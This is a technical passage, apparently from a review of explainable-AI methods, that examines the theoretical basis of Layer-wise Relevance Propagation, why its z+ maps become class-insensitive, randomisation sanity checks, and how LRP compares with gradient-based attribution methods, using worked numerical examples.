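In a deeper network, a unit's relevance also depends on the layers above it and no longer equals its activation. One solution in the paper is to train an auxiliary network to predict the relevance from the activations below, which conserves relevance up to the prediction error. The other, which needs no training, is to write relevance as the activation times a positive factor and treat that factor as constant, although it depends on the activations. The factor then cancels, so the derivation above still works. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents the same argument by defining a "relevance neuron", a unit whose output is the relevance to be redistributed.

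Treating the factor as constant can determine the result. In the small network, where $y = 2h_1 - h_2$ and $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, the z+ rule gives all the output's relevance to $h_1$. When both inputs are 1, $h_1$ has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 3, so the factor is 1.5. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.5 raises the factor to 2. While both hidden units are active, the relevance of $h_1$ is exactly $2h_1 - h_2 = 3x_2$. Expanding that function directly would give 3 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$. The z+ rule gives 1.5 to each only because it treats the factor as constant.

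The training-free version also requires the z+ rule in every layer except the first, so it does not justify composites that use LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output. The paper's ImageNet demonstration also departed from the theory. The two networks had positive biases, which violate the theory's assumptions, so Montavon and colleagues treated them as extra units that could receive relevance. They also bypassed the normalisation layers. The maps covered whole objects, such as a frog or a motorcycle, and ignored most of the background. These maps are evidence that the rules give usable results on such networks, but they don't test the assumptions behind the rules.

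### The critique by Sixt and Landgraf

Later authors relied on the theory when they recommended LRP. Holzinger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that its theoretical underpinning made LRP trustworthy and robust. Sixt and Landgraf quote that passage in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) and argue that the theory cannot support this claim.

Part of their argument is that a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions within which the slopes stay the same. In the small network, for example, the output is $3x_2$ where both hidden units are active but $2x_1 + 2x_2$ where only $h_1$ is, so a root from the wrong region gives the wrong slopes. In a deep network these regions can be tiny, which leaves very little room for a root around an input.

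Sixt and Landgraf prove that this restriction remains when working layer by layer, even though a single ReLU unit has only two linear regions. The relevance being expanded depends on all the layers above, so a root in any layer must stay within the linear region of those layers combined. The training-free version has no mechanism to ensure this.

Sixt and Landgraf checked whether the roots used in practice meet the condition on an untrained network with three ReLU layers, ten units per layer, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the roots that each rule implies and compared the network's gradient at the root with its gradient at the input. The gradients should have matched every time, but no rule they tested reached 100%. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% gave exactly the same network output,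 so moving to them explained none of the score. Two points can have equal gradients and lie in different regions, so the true share of valid roots may be lower. One small random network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often roots fail in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse.

Even valid roots leave a dilemma. Suppose first that the roots stay fixed while the input moves slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole layered procedure then reduces to

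$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. With a root at zero, and zero relevance there, this is Gradient×Input. The theory was supposed to improve on exactly that noisy gradient.

The roots can also move with the input, as they do under the z+ rule. Each step down the network differentiates the relevance from the step above, and that relevance contains the root. If a unit's relevance is $2(h - \tilde{h})$ and $\tilde{h}$ is fixed, its slope with respect to $h$ is 2. If $\tilde{h}$ moves half as fast as $h$, the slope is 1, and if it moves three times as fast, the slope is −4. The relevance at the current input is the same in all three cases, but the layer below receives different scores. The theory does not restrict how the root moves, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation.

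LRP users don't pick roots in such a contrived way, and a convincing principle for choosing roots would answer the objection. Montavon and colleagues suggest that a root should be close to the input and should itself be a possible input. But many points satisfy both conditions, and even the z+ rule uses the nearest root only along one convenient line. Sixt and Landgraf quote looser advice from the 2019 overview chapter by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, which recommends asking the user which kind of explanation is most understandable, although an understandable explanation can still be wrong about the model.

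Keeping more terms of the expansion doesn't help either. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) proved that, under the theory's assumption about relevance, the higher-order terms lead to the same rules. Smooth activation functions would allow roots anywhere, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each additional layer then introduces a higher-order derivative, whose behaviour is unclear.

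### Defending the rules by their results

LRP's rules came before the derivation, and flaws in the proof don't make their maps any worse. Binder and colleagues write that LRP has consistently produced highly faithful explanations for convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, a newer type of sequence model, even though the reasons "remain insufficiently understood". Sarpong and Commey describe composites as empirically more faithful than any single rule. The z+ rule is close to what the theory prescribes, but every composite beat it throughout Kohlbrenner and colleagues' localisation test on Pascal VOC, so practitioners who followed the tests did better than they would have by following the theory.

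This seems the best reply available, and it is a good reason to use LRP, but it limits what a user can claim. A theorem about ReLU networks would cover a network that nobody has tested, whereas a good result on VGG-16 may not carry over to another architecture or dataset. Sixt and Landgraf add that such tests are partly circular. We want an explanation because we don't know how the model works, so when a map looks wrong, we can't easily tell whether the method failed or the model does something odd.

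Relevance scores need testing even when a rule conserves relevance, because some rules give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output, as Sarpong and Commey note. For example, if the inputs are never negative, $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ always equals $x_2$, so $x_1$ has no effect. But when both inputs are 1, the z+ rule gives each of them a relevance of 0.5. The resulting map is still consistent in the sense of Montavon and colleagues.

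### Relevance as an optimal flow

Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections, with conservation as a constraint, instead of using Taylor expansions. Many flows satisfy this constraint. To choose among them, the user supplies a reference, which assigns each active connection a number $\rho_{ij}$ taken from the forward pass. A flow divides each unit's relevance in certain proportions. Relative entropy measures how far these are from the reference's proportions, and is zero when they match.

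Their theorem assumes that the reference values entering each active hidden unit, and the output being explained, do not add up to zero. Exactly one conserving flow then has zero relative entropy to the reference, and it sends

$$\frac{\rho_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} \rho_{i'j}} R_j$$

from unit $j$ to unit $i$. For references with mixed signs, the definition of relative entropy includes an extra condition on the signs of the flow. Taking the signed contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, and taking only the positive ones gives the z+ rule. LRP-αβ follows if every unit has both positive and negative contributions. Where a unit has only one kind, the theorem selects the correction that restores the total in the small network, dividing all the unit's relevance among the contributions it does have.

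These results are exact and don't require a root in the right linear region. They also cover networks whose output can jump, such as those that route each input to one of several sub-networks. But the minimum of zero is expected, because a proportional rule matches its own proportions by construction. The rules now depend on a free choice of reference instead of a free choice of root point. Gibaru and Nyiri say that the theorem does not identify a correct reference or guarantee faithfulness.

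The framework yields new rules and testable predictions. One new rule sends a larger share of a unit's relevance to its positive contributions when the unit is more active. It had the highest faithfulness of the rules tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative. The theory also predicts that LRP-0, unlike the z+ rule, will show the jumps seen earlier in the small network. This fits the results on VGG-16, where adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the other rules' maps by 0.06% to 0.11%.

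### Bounds for averaged maps

Binder and colleagues ask a narrower question: how quickly does an average of relevance maps settle down? Such averages arise when someone explains many altered copies of one image, for example a tissue scan with varied colours or a photograph with added noise. The limits on relevance described earlier give a range $B$ within which a pixel's score must lie, as a share of the starting relevance. If the $m$ copies are independent random draws, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the pixel's average differs from its long-run value by at most

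$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For the z+ rule $B$ is 1. For LRP-αβ with α = 2 and ten layers it is 786,432.

The guarantee is too loose to be useful for planning an experiment. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the average pixel receives about 1/50,000 of the relevance. To keep the error below that amount with 95% probability, the formula requires more than four billion copies, even under the z+ rule. Real scores presumably vary far less than the bound allows, so far fewer copies should be enough. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the average, and a stable average can still produce a misleading map.

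These bounds do not depend on the size of the weights, which Binder and colleagues count as a form of robustness. They also use this property to explain why LRP maps change little when experimenters replace a network's trained parameters with random ones. That is less reassuring, since a map that hardly changes may reflect little of what the network learned.

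## Does the explanation depend on the class being explained?

In a photograph of a zebra beside an elephant, the relevance map for "zebra" should differ from the map for "elephant", because the network needs different evidence to recognise each animal. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp found that LRP can fail to show any such difference. They used the z+ rule in every layer except the first, where they used the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule. For each image they made four maps, one for each of the three most likely classes and a single map for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. In pictures of zebras and elephants, VGG-16's maps for either class highlighted both animals.

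Someone who wants to delete a feature needs to know which class it supports. If a relevance map highlights a watermark for every class, the lower layers evidently respond to the watermark, but it may not raise the network's score for "horse".

### Products of non-negative matrices

The forward pass does not depend on which class the user chooses to explain, so a given image always produces the same activations. The z+ rule divides each unit's relevance in proportions that depend only on the activations and weights, so these proportions are also the same for every class. They can be written as one matrix per layer, in which each column lists the shares that one upper unit gives to the units below. The class determines only the starting relevance, which the backward pass multiplies by these matrices in turn.

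Under the z+ rule, the matrices contain no negative numbers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that a long product of such matrices approaches rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column. Multiplying any starting relevance by a rank-1 matrix gives a multiple of that column. The layers near the output, including the one that computes the class scores, can then change the size and sign of the whole map but not its pattern. Rescaling the map for display also removes the differences in size.

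Two units per layer are enough to see this. Suppose each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All the relevance starts on the first unit for one class and on the second unit for the other. The cosine similarity in the last column is 1 when two maps have the same pattern.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
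|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.72 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.95 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.9998 |

Each layer mixes the two shares and reduces the difference between them to 40% of what it was.

The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Non-negative columns are at right angles only if the two upper units have no lower unit in common. Fully connected layers meet these conditions, but a convolution with 1×1 filters does not, because it keeps locations separate and convergence happens independently at each one. Larger filters overlap and mix neighbouring locations, but more slowly than a fully connected layer.

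A theorem about infinitely long matrix products doesn't establish how close to convergence a network with 16 layers gets, so Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns pointed in the same direction up to rounding error. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only a little. However, the simulation treated all filters as 1×1, so it could not measure how quickly locations mix.

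Gu and colleagues had instead argued that the maps are similar because the same units are active and the same pooling connections are open for every class, so relevance always reaches the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and their results support them, because gradient maps change with the class even though the gradient passes through the same active units and pooling connections.

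Negative shares can prevent convergence, but they can also inflate the scores. Under LRP-0, a unit might give 1.5 times its relevance to one lower unit and −0.5 times to the other. These shares still add up to 1, so relevance is conserved. If every layer in the example worked this way, the two classes would end up with (16.5, −15.5) and (−15.5, 16.5) after five layers. The maps would stay distinct, but the scores in each would be many times larger in magnitude than the relevance they divide, and would almost cancel when added.

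### Tests on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On 200 validation images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. This is the random-logit test (logits are the class scores before softmax). They measured the maps' similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

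The methods that converge, including the z+ rule, had an SSIM very close to 1. The others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one VGG-16 example, Sixt and colleagues rescaled the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The absolute differences summed to 0.000371.

They also introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence, which doesn't depend on any particular class. They replaced the relevance at one layer with random numbers, passed these down by the usual rule, and repeated this with other random numbers. At each layer below, they computed the cosine similarity of the two results. If it approaches 1, the starting relevance has stopped affecting the pattern. They used five random vectors for each of the 200 images, which gave 1,000 backward paths.

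Every method tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99, although LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge. Even on the network with six layers, its median similarity exceeded 0.999999. LRP-αβ with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although its matrices contain negative numbers, so the theorem does not cover it.

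For convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues compute these similarities separately at each location. A value near 1 means only that the channels at a location keep the same proportions. Changing the class being explained could still move relevance from one part of the image to another, so the random-logit test is better evidence that whole maps coincide.

An experiment on DeepLIFT supports the matrix explanation. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each feed into the other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, leaving two separate chains of matrices, DeepLIFT converged too.

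The alternatives to the z+ rule tend to be noisy. LRP-0 has the same shattered gradients as Gradient×Input. So does a common version of DeepLIFT, which Ancona and colleagues showed is equal to Gradient×Input if the network has no biases and the reference is zero. Raising α to 5 reduced convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier, and the rule still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

### Randomising the network's parameters

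Sixt and colleagues began with a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down until the whole network is random, and compare the new map with the original after each step. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the others unchanged. A map that stays the same throughout is useless for debugging the model.

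They also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorised the training labels, but it predicts the labels of new images no better than chance. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps contain no information about how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by gradients to produce a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation failed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers were randomised. With the bug fixed, randomising the last layer still did not change the maps.

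The results for Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores. On Inception v3, an image classifier, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. The rank correlation for signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Multiplying by the input preserves the picture's outline even when the gradient is meaningless. This may be why Kohlbrenner and colleagues, judging maps by eye, found that LRP-0 could hardly separate a dog from a cat on VGG-16, although the SSIM between its maps for different classes was well below 1 in the later random-logit test.

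Sixt and colleagues extended the test to the LRP rules. For the methods that converge, SSIM stayed close to 1 on VGG-16 even after they randomised some convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z+ map, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher similarity. The methods divided the same way on ResNet-50.

### How far the reply succeeds

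In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, object to using this test to rank explanation methods. They accept that a map should change when the parameters do, but argue that a larger change is not necessarily better.

SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps that don't correlate negatively, unrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM. Rank correlation and squared error have the same problem. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore do very well on a test that rewards low similarity, and gradient methods benefit from being noisy.

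An experiment in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) helps estimate the size of this advantage. Hedström, Weber and colleagues averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. Gradient methods then did worse, while the z+ rule was barely affected. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only roughly a tenth of the gap.

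Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should give that pixel no relevance before or after randomisation. They randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 with five different seeds. Parts of a face, a hat and the outline of a fish kept their relevance, while a lake and some grass remained irrelevant. A map of the total activation at layer 12, computed without the layers above, showed much of the same pattern.

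Residual connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones because the signal could bypass that layer. The LRP map barely changed, as expected of a faithful explanation.

Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of a second group of the same size, and the next layer's weights are random with a mean of zero. Binder and colleagues prove that if the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's exceeds it in at most about 3% of cases. This is a good reason to expect the same regions to matter after randomisation. But a random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a region that supported the class may now count against it. Binder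 and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the signs when comparing maps. The z+ rule discards negative contributions, so it can show this reversal only as a loss of relevance, which the layers below then blur.

Their remaining argument is that LRP does well in tests that cover the highest-scoring patches of an image and measure how much the prediction falls. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, several LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. This shows that the maps highlight pixels that matter to the prediction. But most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map that highlighted this object for every class would also do well. Guided Backpropagation did well even though its maps hardly depend on the last layer.

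The reply therefore shows that methods shouldn't be ranked by their SSIM after randomisation, and that some similarity doesn't mean a method has failed. The random-logit test differs because it leaves every weight unchanged. Noise may lower the SSIM of gradient maps in that test, but it can't push the SSIM of z+ maps towards 1. The argument about lower layers applies in part, since pixels that those layers ignore should be irrelevant to every class. But it doesn't explain why the maps for a cat and a spaniel should also agree on the pixels that the lower layers do respond to.

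The reply also does not explain the cosine similarities, which show two random sets of relevance converging in an unchanged network. Binder and colleagues ran no random-logit test, and their illustrations used LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, which preserves class information better than using the z+ rule throughout. The finding of Sixt and colleagues still stands as an objection to using the z+ rule in every layer.

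### Newer tests

Hedström and colleagues also devised a faster randomisation test that doesn't compare maps directly. It compares the entropy of a map's scores, which measures how widely the values spread, between the trained network and a fully random one. If the explanation follows the model, entropy should be higher for the random network. The new test changed the rankings considerably and put Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient. No method was consistently best. In some settings, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked slightly below random scores.

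All the methods Hedström and colleagues tried changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so all passed the yes-or-no version of the test, which Binder and colleagues consider legitimate. Even Guided Backpropagation passed, which suggests that this version is easy to pass. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably the original test and their two new ones respond to small and large disturbances, and the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

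*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also reports a problem with non-negative matrices. It tests SplitLRP, a variant that sends relevance through a stream of non-negative weight matrices. On VGG-16, changing the weights of the last three layers did not change SplitLRP's maps. The paper attributes this to the matrices making the signal explode, rather than to convergence towards rank 1. A version that splits the network only at layer 26, and so uses fewer of these matrices, produced maps that depended more on the trained weights.

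Researchers now often report the random-logit test separately. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses it alongside the entropy test to evaluate explanations of satellite and aerial images. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces SSIM with the absolute correlation between the two maps, and treats the result as a check on class specificity rather than faithfulness. Using the absolute value penalises maps that only reverse their sign, but it would also penalise a correct explanation of a two-class model in which all evidence for one class counts equally against the other.

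Convergence isn't the only reason maps for different classes can be similar. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared maps for each image's two most likely classes and measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half. The paper tested five methods from the Grad-CAM family, but not LRP, on four convolutional architectures and two datasets. Most failed, even though Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test and does not multiply long chains of non-negative matrices. Some overlap is legitimate because the two most likely classes are often closely related, such as two breeds of dog, but the overlap persisted for quite different classes too.

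### Composites and contrastive LRP

Composites avoid the z+ rule near the output, so relevance can still differ between classes when it reaches the convolutional layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested localisation on Pascal VOC photographs, and composites scored higher than the z+ rule, which is evidence that this works. Many of the photographs contain several kinds of object, and the test scored a separate map for each class present, about 15,000 maps in all, so a map that highlighted every object would score lower.

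Sixt and colleagues tested composites with α = 1 and α = 2 in the convolutional layers. Randomizing the parameters of VGG-16 changed the maps, but mostly by making some regions stronger and others weaker. The fine detail within each region stayed the same. The cosine similarities showed the same pattern, with no convergence in the fully connected layers and convergence beginning as soon as the convolutional rule applied. A VGG-16 composite can thus indicate that the zebra mattered and the elephant did not, but whether the stripes or the outline mattered is much less certain.

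Composites helped less on ResNet-50, where Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not prevent global convergence. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and the pooling layer below it gives the same gradient to every location. The last feature map is only 7 by 7, so a few 3×3 convolutions are enough to mix information from the whole image. Both networks in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' test end in several fully connected layers, so the good results from that test may not carry over to residual networks.

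Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a map for the opposite of the class:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

In the first version, CLRP1, the dual map spreads the class's score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it from there. CLRP2 reverses the sign of the weights leading to the class. The class's map and its dual start with the same total, so subtracting the dual cancels whatever they share. In the example with two units, subtracting the second class's map after five layers gives (0.010, −0.010), and removing the negative value leaves (0.010, 0). Rescaled for display, this looks like a clear preference for the first input, although it comes from only 1% of the relevance.

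Sixt and colleagues correctly object that the subtraction leaves the convergence unchanged and only magnifies a tiny remainder, but that remainder may still be informative. In the zebra and elephant pictures, contrastive LRP highlighted only the animal that belonged to the class. To test this numerically, Gu and colleagues took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, replaced a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the highest-scoring point in each with average values, and measured how much the class score fell.

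| Network | Random point | Guided Backpropagation | LRP | CLRP1 | CLRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 |
| VGG-16 | 0.081 | 0.448 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 |

The contrastive versions improved on LRP by more than 20% on AlexNet but by about 5% or less on VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation did best on VGG-16 although its maps barely depend on the class, so the test mainly measures how well a method finds the object.

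In a more convincing experiment, Gu and colleagues separately explained eight active units from VGG-16's first fully connected layer, using a picture of a toyshop. LRP gave eight almost identical maps, while CLRP2's maps highlighted different toys. When the researchers covered the patch that CLRP2 had selected for a unit, that unit's activation often fell the most. CLRP2's maps therefore contained real information about individual units, at least in this picture. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that maps for closely related classes still look alike.

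A contrastive map shows only why the network favours this class over others, and its relevance scores, unlike those of an ordinary map, do not add up to the output. If a watermark raised the scores for "horse" and many other classes by similar amounts, its relevance would largely cancel, and the map might not highlight it even though the "horse" score depended on it.

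## Why does LRP disagree with other attribution methods?

Whether LRP disagrees with another method depends first on the propagation rule. In ReLU networks with max-pooling, LRP-0 gives exactly the same scores as Gradient×Input. Changing the rule, the activation function, the baseline or how the computation is split into layers produces disagreements.

### Where LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

In the last step of the backward pass, each unit's relevance is its activation times a factor, $R_i = x_i c_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that $c_i$ is always the derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$.

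1. At the output, relevance equals the score, so the factor is 1. This is also the derivative of the output with respect to itself.
2. Suppose the factors equal the derivatives in some layer. An active ReLU unit has an activation equal to its total, so dividing its relevance $x_j c_j$ by $z_j$ leaves $c_j$. An inactive unit has no relevance to pass on.
3. Each unit in the layer below therefore gets the factor $c_i = \sum_j w_{ij} c_j$, where the sum runs over the active units only.
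4. This is the chain rule for a ReLU layer, because the slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The factors in the lower layer are then derivatives too, and so on down to the inputs.

The proof covers max-pooling if the largest value in each patch receives all the relevance, because the derivative is 1 for that value and 0 for the others. Treating max-pooling as average pooling breaks the equivalence. The proof also requires using LRP-0 in every layer, with each bias in the denominator and ε set to zero, and starting the explanation from the score before any softmax or sigmoid.

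Step 2 requires a unit's activation divided by its total to equal its slope. Shrikumar and colleagues' condition, that the activation functions must be piecewise linear, is slightly too broad to guarantee this. For example, a unit whose activation stops rising at 1 is piecewise linear, but at a total of 2 the ratio is one half and the slope is zero.

Ancona and colleagues extend the result to other activation functions. They show that LRP-ε, with a negligible ε, still multiplies the input by a kind of gradient, but replaces each unit's slope with $g(z)/z$, the unit's output divided by its total. For tanh, which passes through zero, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. A sigmoid outputs one half when its total is zero, so the ratio grows without limit near zero. At a total of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. On networks with sigmoid units that classified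 handwritten digits, LRP-ε concentrated the relevance on a few pixels and produced no meaningful map.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends using this equivalence to compute LRP-0 as Gradient×Input, which involves no division and so needs no stabilising constant.

Like Gradient×Input, LRP-0 can also assign zero relevance to an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues use the network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Gradient×Input gives $x$ a score of zero, although $x$ is the only input and setting it to 0 would lower the output to 0. They credit LRP with avoiding this failure, but LRP-0 does not, because the hidden unit is inactive at $x = 2$ and all the relevance goes to the constant 1 outside the ReLU.

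### The small network again

The network from the earlier worked example, $y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, outputs 3 when both inputs are 1. With zero as the baseline, the methods give these scores:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
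| z+ rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

LRP-0 and Gradient×Input give $x_1$ nothing because its effects cancel near (1, 1), as shown earlier.

The slopes are the same all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as Gradient×Input. This is true of any ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero, because multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number, so the same units stay active along the whole line from zero. The two methods can differ when the network has biases. For example, for $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1, while Gradient×Input gives it 0.

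A leave-one-out score instead changes one input and holds the other at 1. Lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 has no effect on the output. The second hidden unit switches off at 0.5, and lowering $x_1$ from there to 0 reduces the output from 3 to 2. LRP-0 therefore correctly describes the effect of small changes in $x_1$ but not the effect of deleting it. The leave-one-out scores add up to 4 because each measures a removal from the full input, and the effects of the two removals overlap.

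Shapley values average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, the output stays at 0, and $x_2$ then raises it to 3. If $x_2$ is added first, it raises the output to 2, and $x_1$ then adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$.

The z+ rule shows which inputs contributed to the positive part of the calculation, but it doesn't estimate how changing the inputs would affect the output.

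Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out scores on a handwritten zero. Only Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit. They then set pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The leave-one-out ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Their explanation is that removing one middle pixel hardly matters while its neighbours remain, but removing many together does. Scores that describe one pixel at a time are therefore an unreliable guide to masking a whole region.

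### Net and gross contributions

Under LRP-0, an input that the network uses heavily in opposing ways, like $x_1$ in the small network, can look the same as one it doesn't use. The z+ rule can make an input look helpful when its net effect is zero or harmful.

Which rule gives the better summary depends partly on whether real inputs contain much evidence against the predicted class. Ancona and colleagues found that they do. For handwritten digits, setting some pixels to zero raised the score of the class being explained. To test the attribution scores more generally, they drew 100 random groups of inputs of a given size and correlated each group's total attribution with the change in output when they set the group to zero. They averaged the result over a thousand examples from each dataset. For at least some group sizes the correlation was close to 1, which would be hard to achieve if the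 negative attributions were noise. However, keeping negative contributions is an advantage only if a rule gets their signs right, and on Inception v3, a much larger image classifier, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP-ε all predicted the signs poorly.

The problem is worse when a network predicts a quantity instead of a class. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out that weather reflects a balance between processes that push in opposite directions, and that a rule favouring positive contributions distorts that balance. They still consider the z+ rule a natural choice for one network that estimates radar reflectivity from satellite images and lightning data, because its output is never negative and its users care most about extreme values.

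### The zero baseline

LRP-0 has no baseline setting, but it behaves as if the baseline were zero. An input of zero gets no relevance, however large its weights. The meaning of zero depends on how the data is encoded.

Take a single ReLU unit that adds two inputs, both equal to 2, and outputs 4. LRP-0 gives each input a relevance of 2. Suppose an engineer changes the units of the first input so that every value is 3 higher, and adds a bias of −3 to compensate. The first input is now 5, and the unit outputs 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 as before. The output matches the old one for every possible example, but the relevance does not:

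| Method | Original inputs (2, 2) | Shifted inputs (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 2, 2 | 5, 2 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 2, 2 | 2.86, 1.14 |
| z+ rule | 2, 2 | 2.86, 1.14 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 2, 2 | 2.86, 1.14 |
| Integrated Gradients from (3, 0) | – | 2, 2 |

The scores in the last row match the original ones because an input of 3 after the shift corresponds to 0 before it. Leave-one-out scores also depend on the replacement value. Replacing the shifted input with 0 lowers the output by 4, but replacing it with 3 lowers the output by 2, as in the original.

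Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this experiment on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They shifted the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had identical weights and made identical predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced the same maps for both networks. The maps from Gradient×Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed. With a black image as the baseline, the Integrated Gradients maps stayed the same, because the baseline's pixel values shifted along with the input's.

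The black background is zero in the first encoding, and the brightest ink is zero in the second. Under LRP-0, relevance can therefore fall only on the ink in the first encoding, and the brightest ink can receive none in the second. Kindermans and colleagues also added constants that varied across pixels in a checkerboard pattern. The checkerboard appeared in the maps of every attribution method they tested, even with a black baseline, except for PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from the data.

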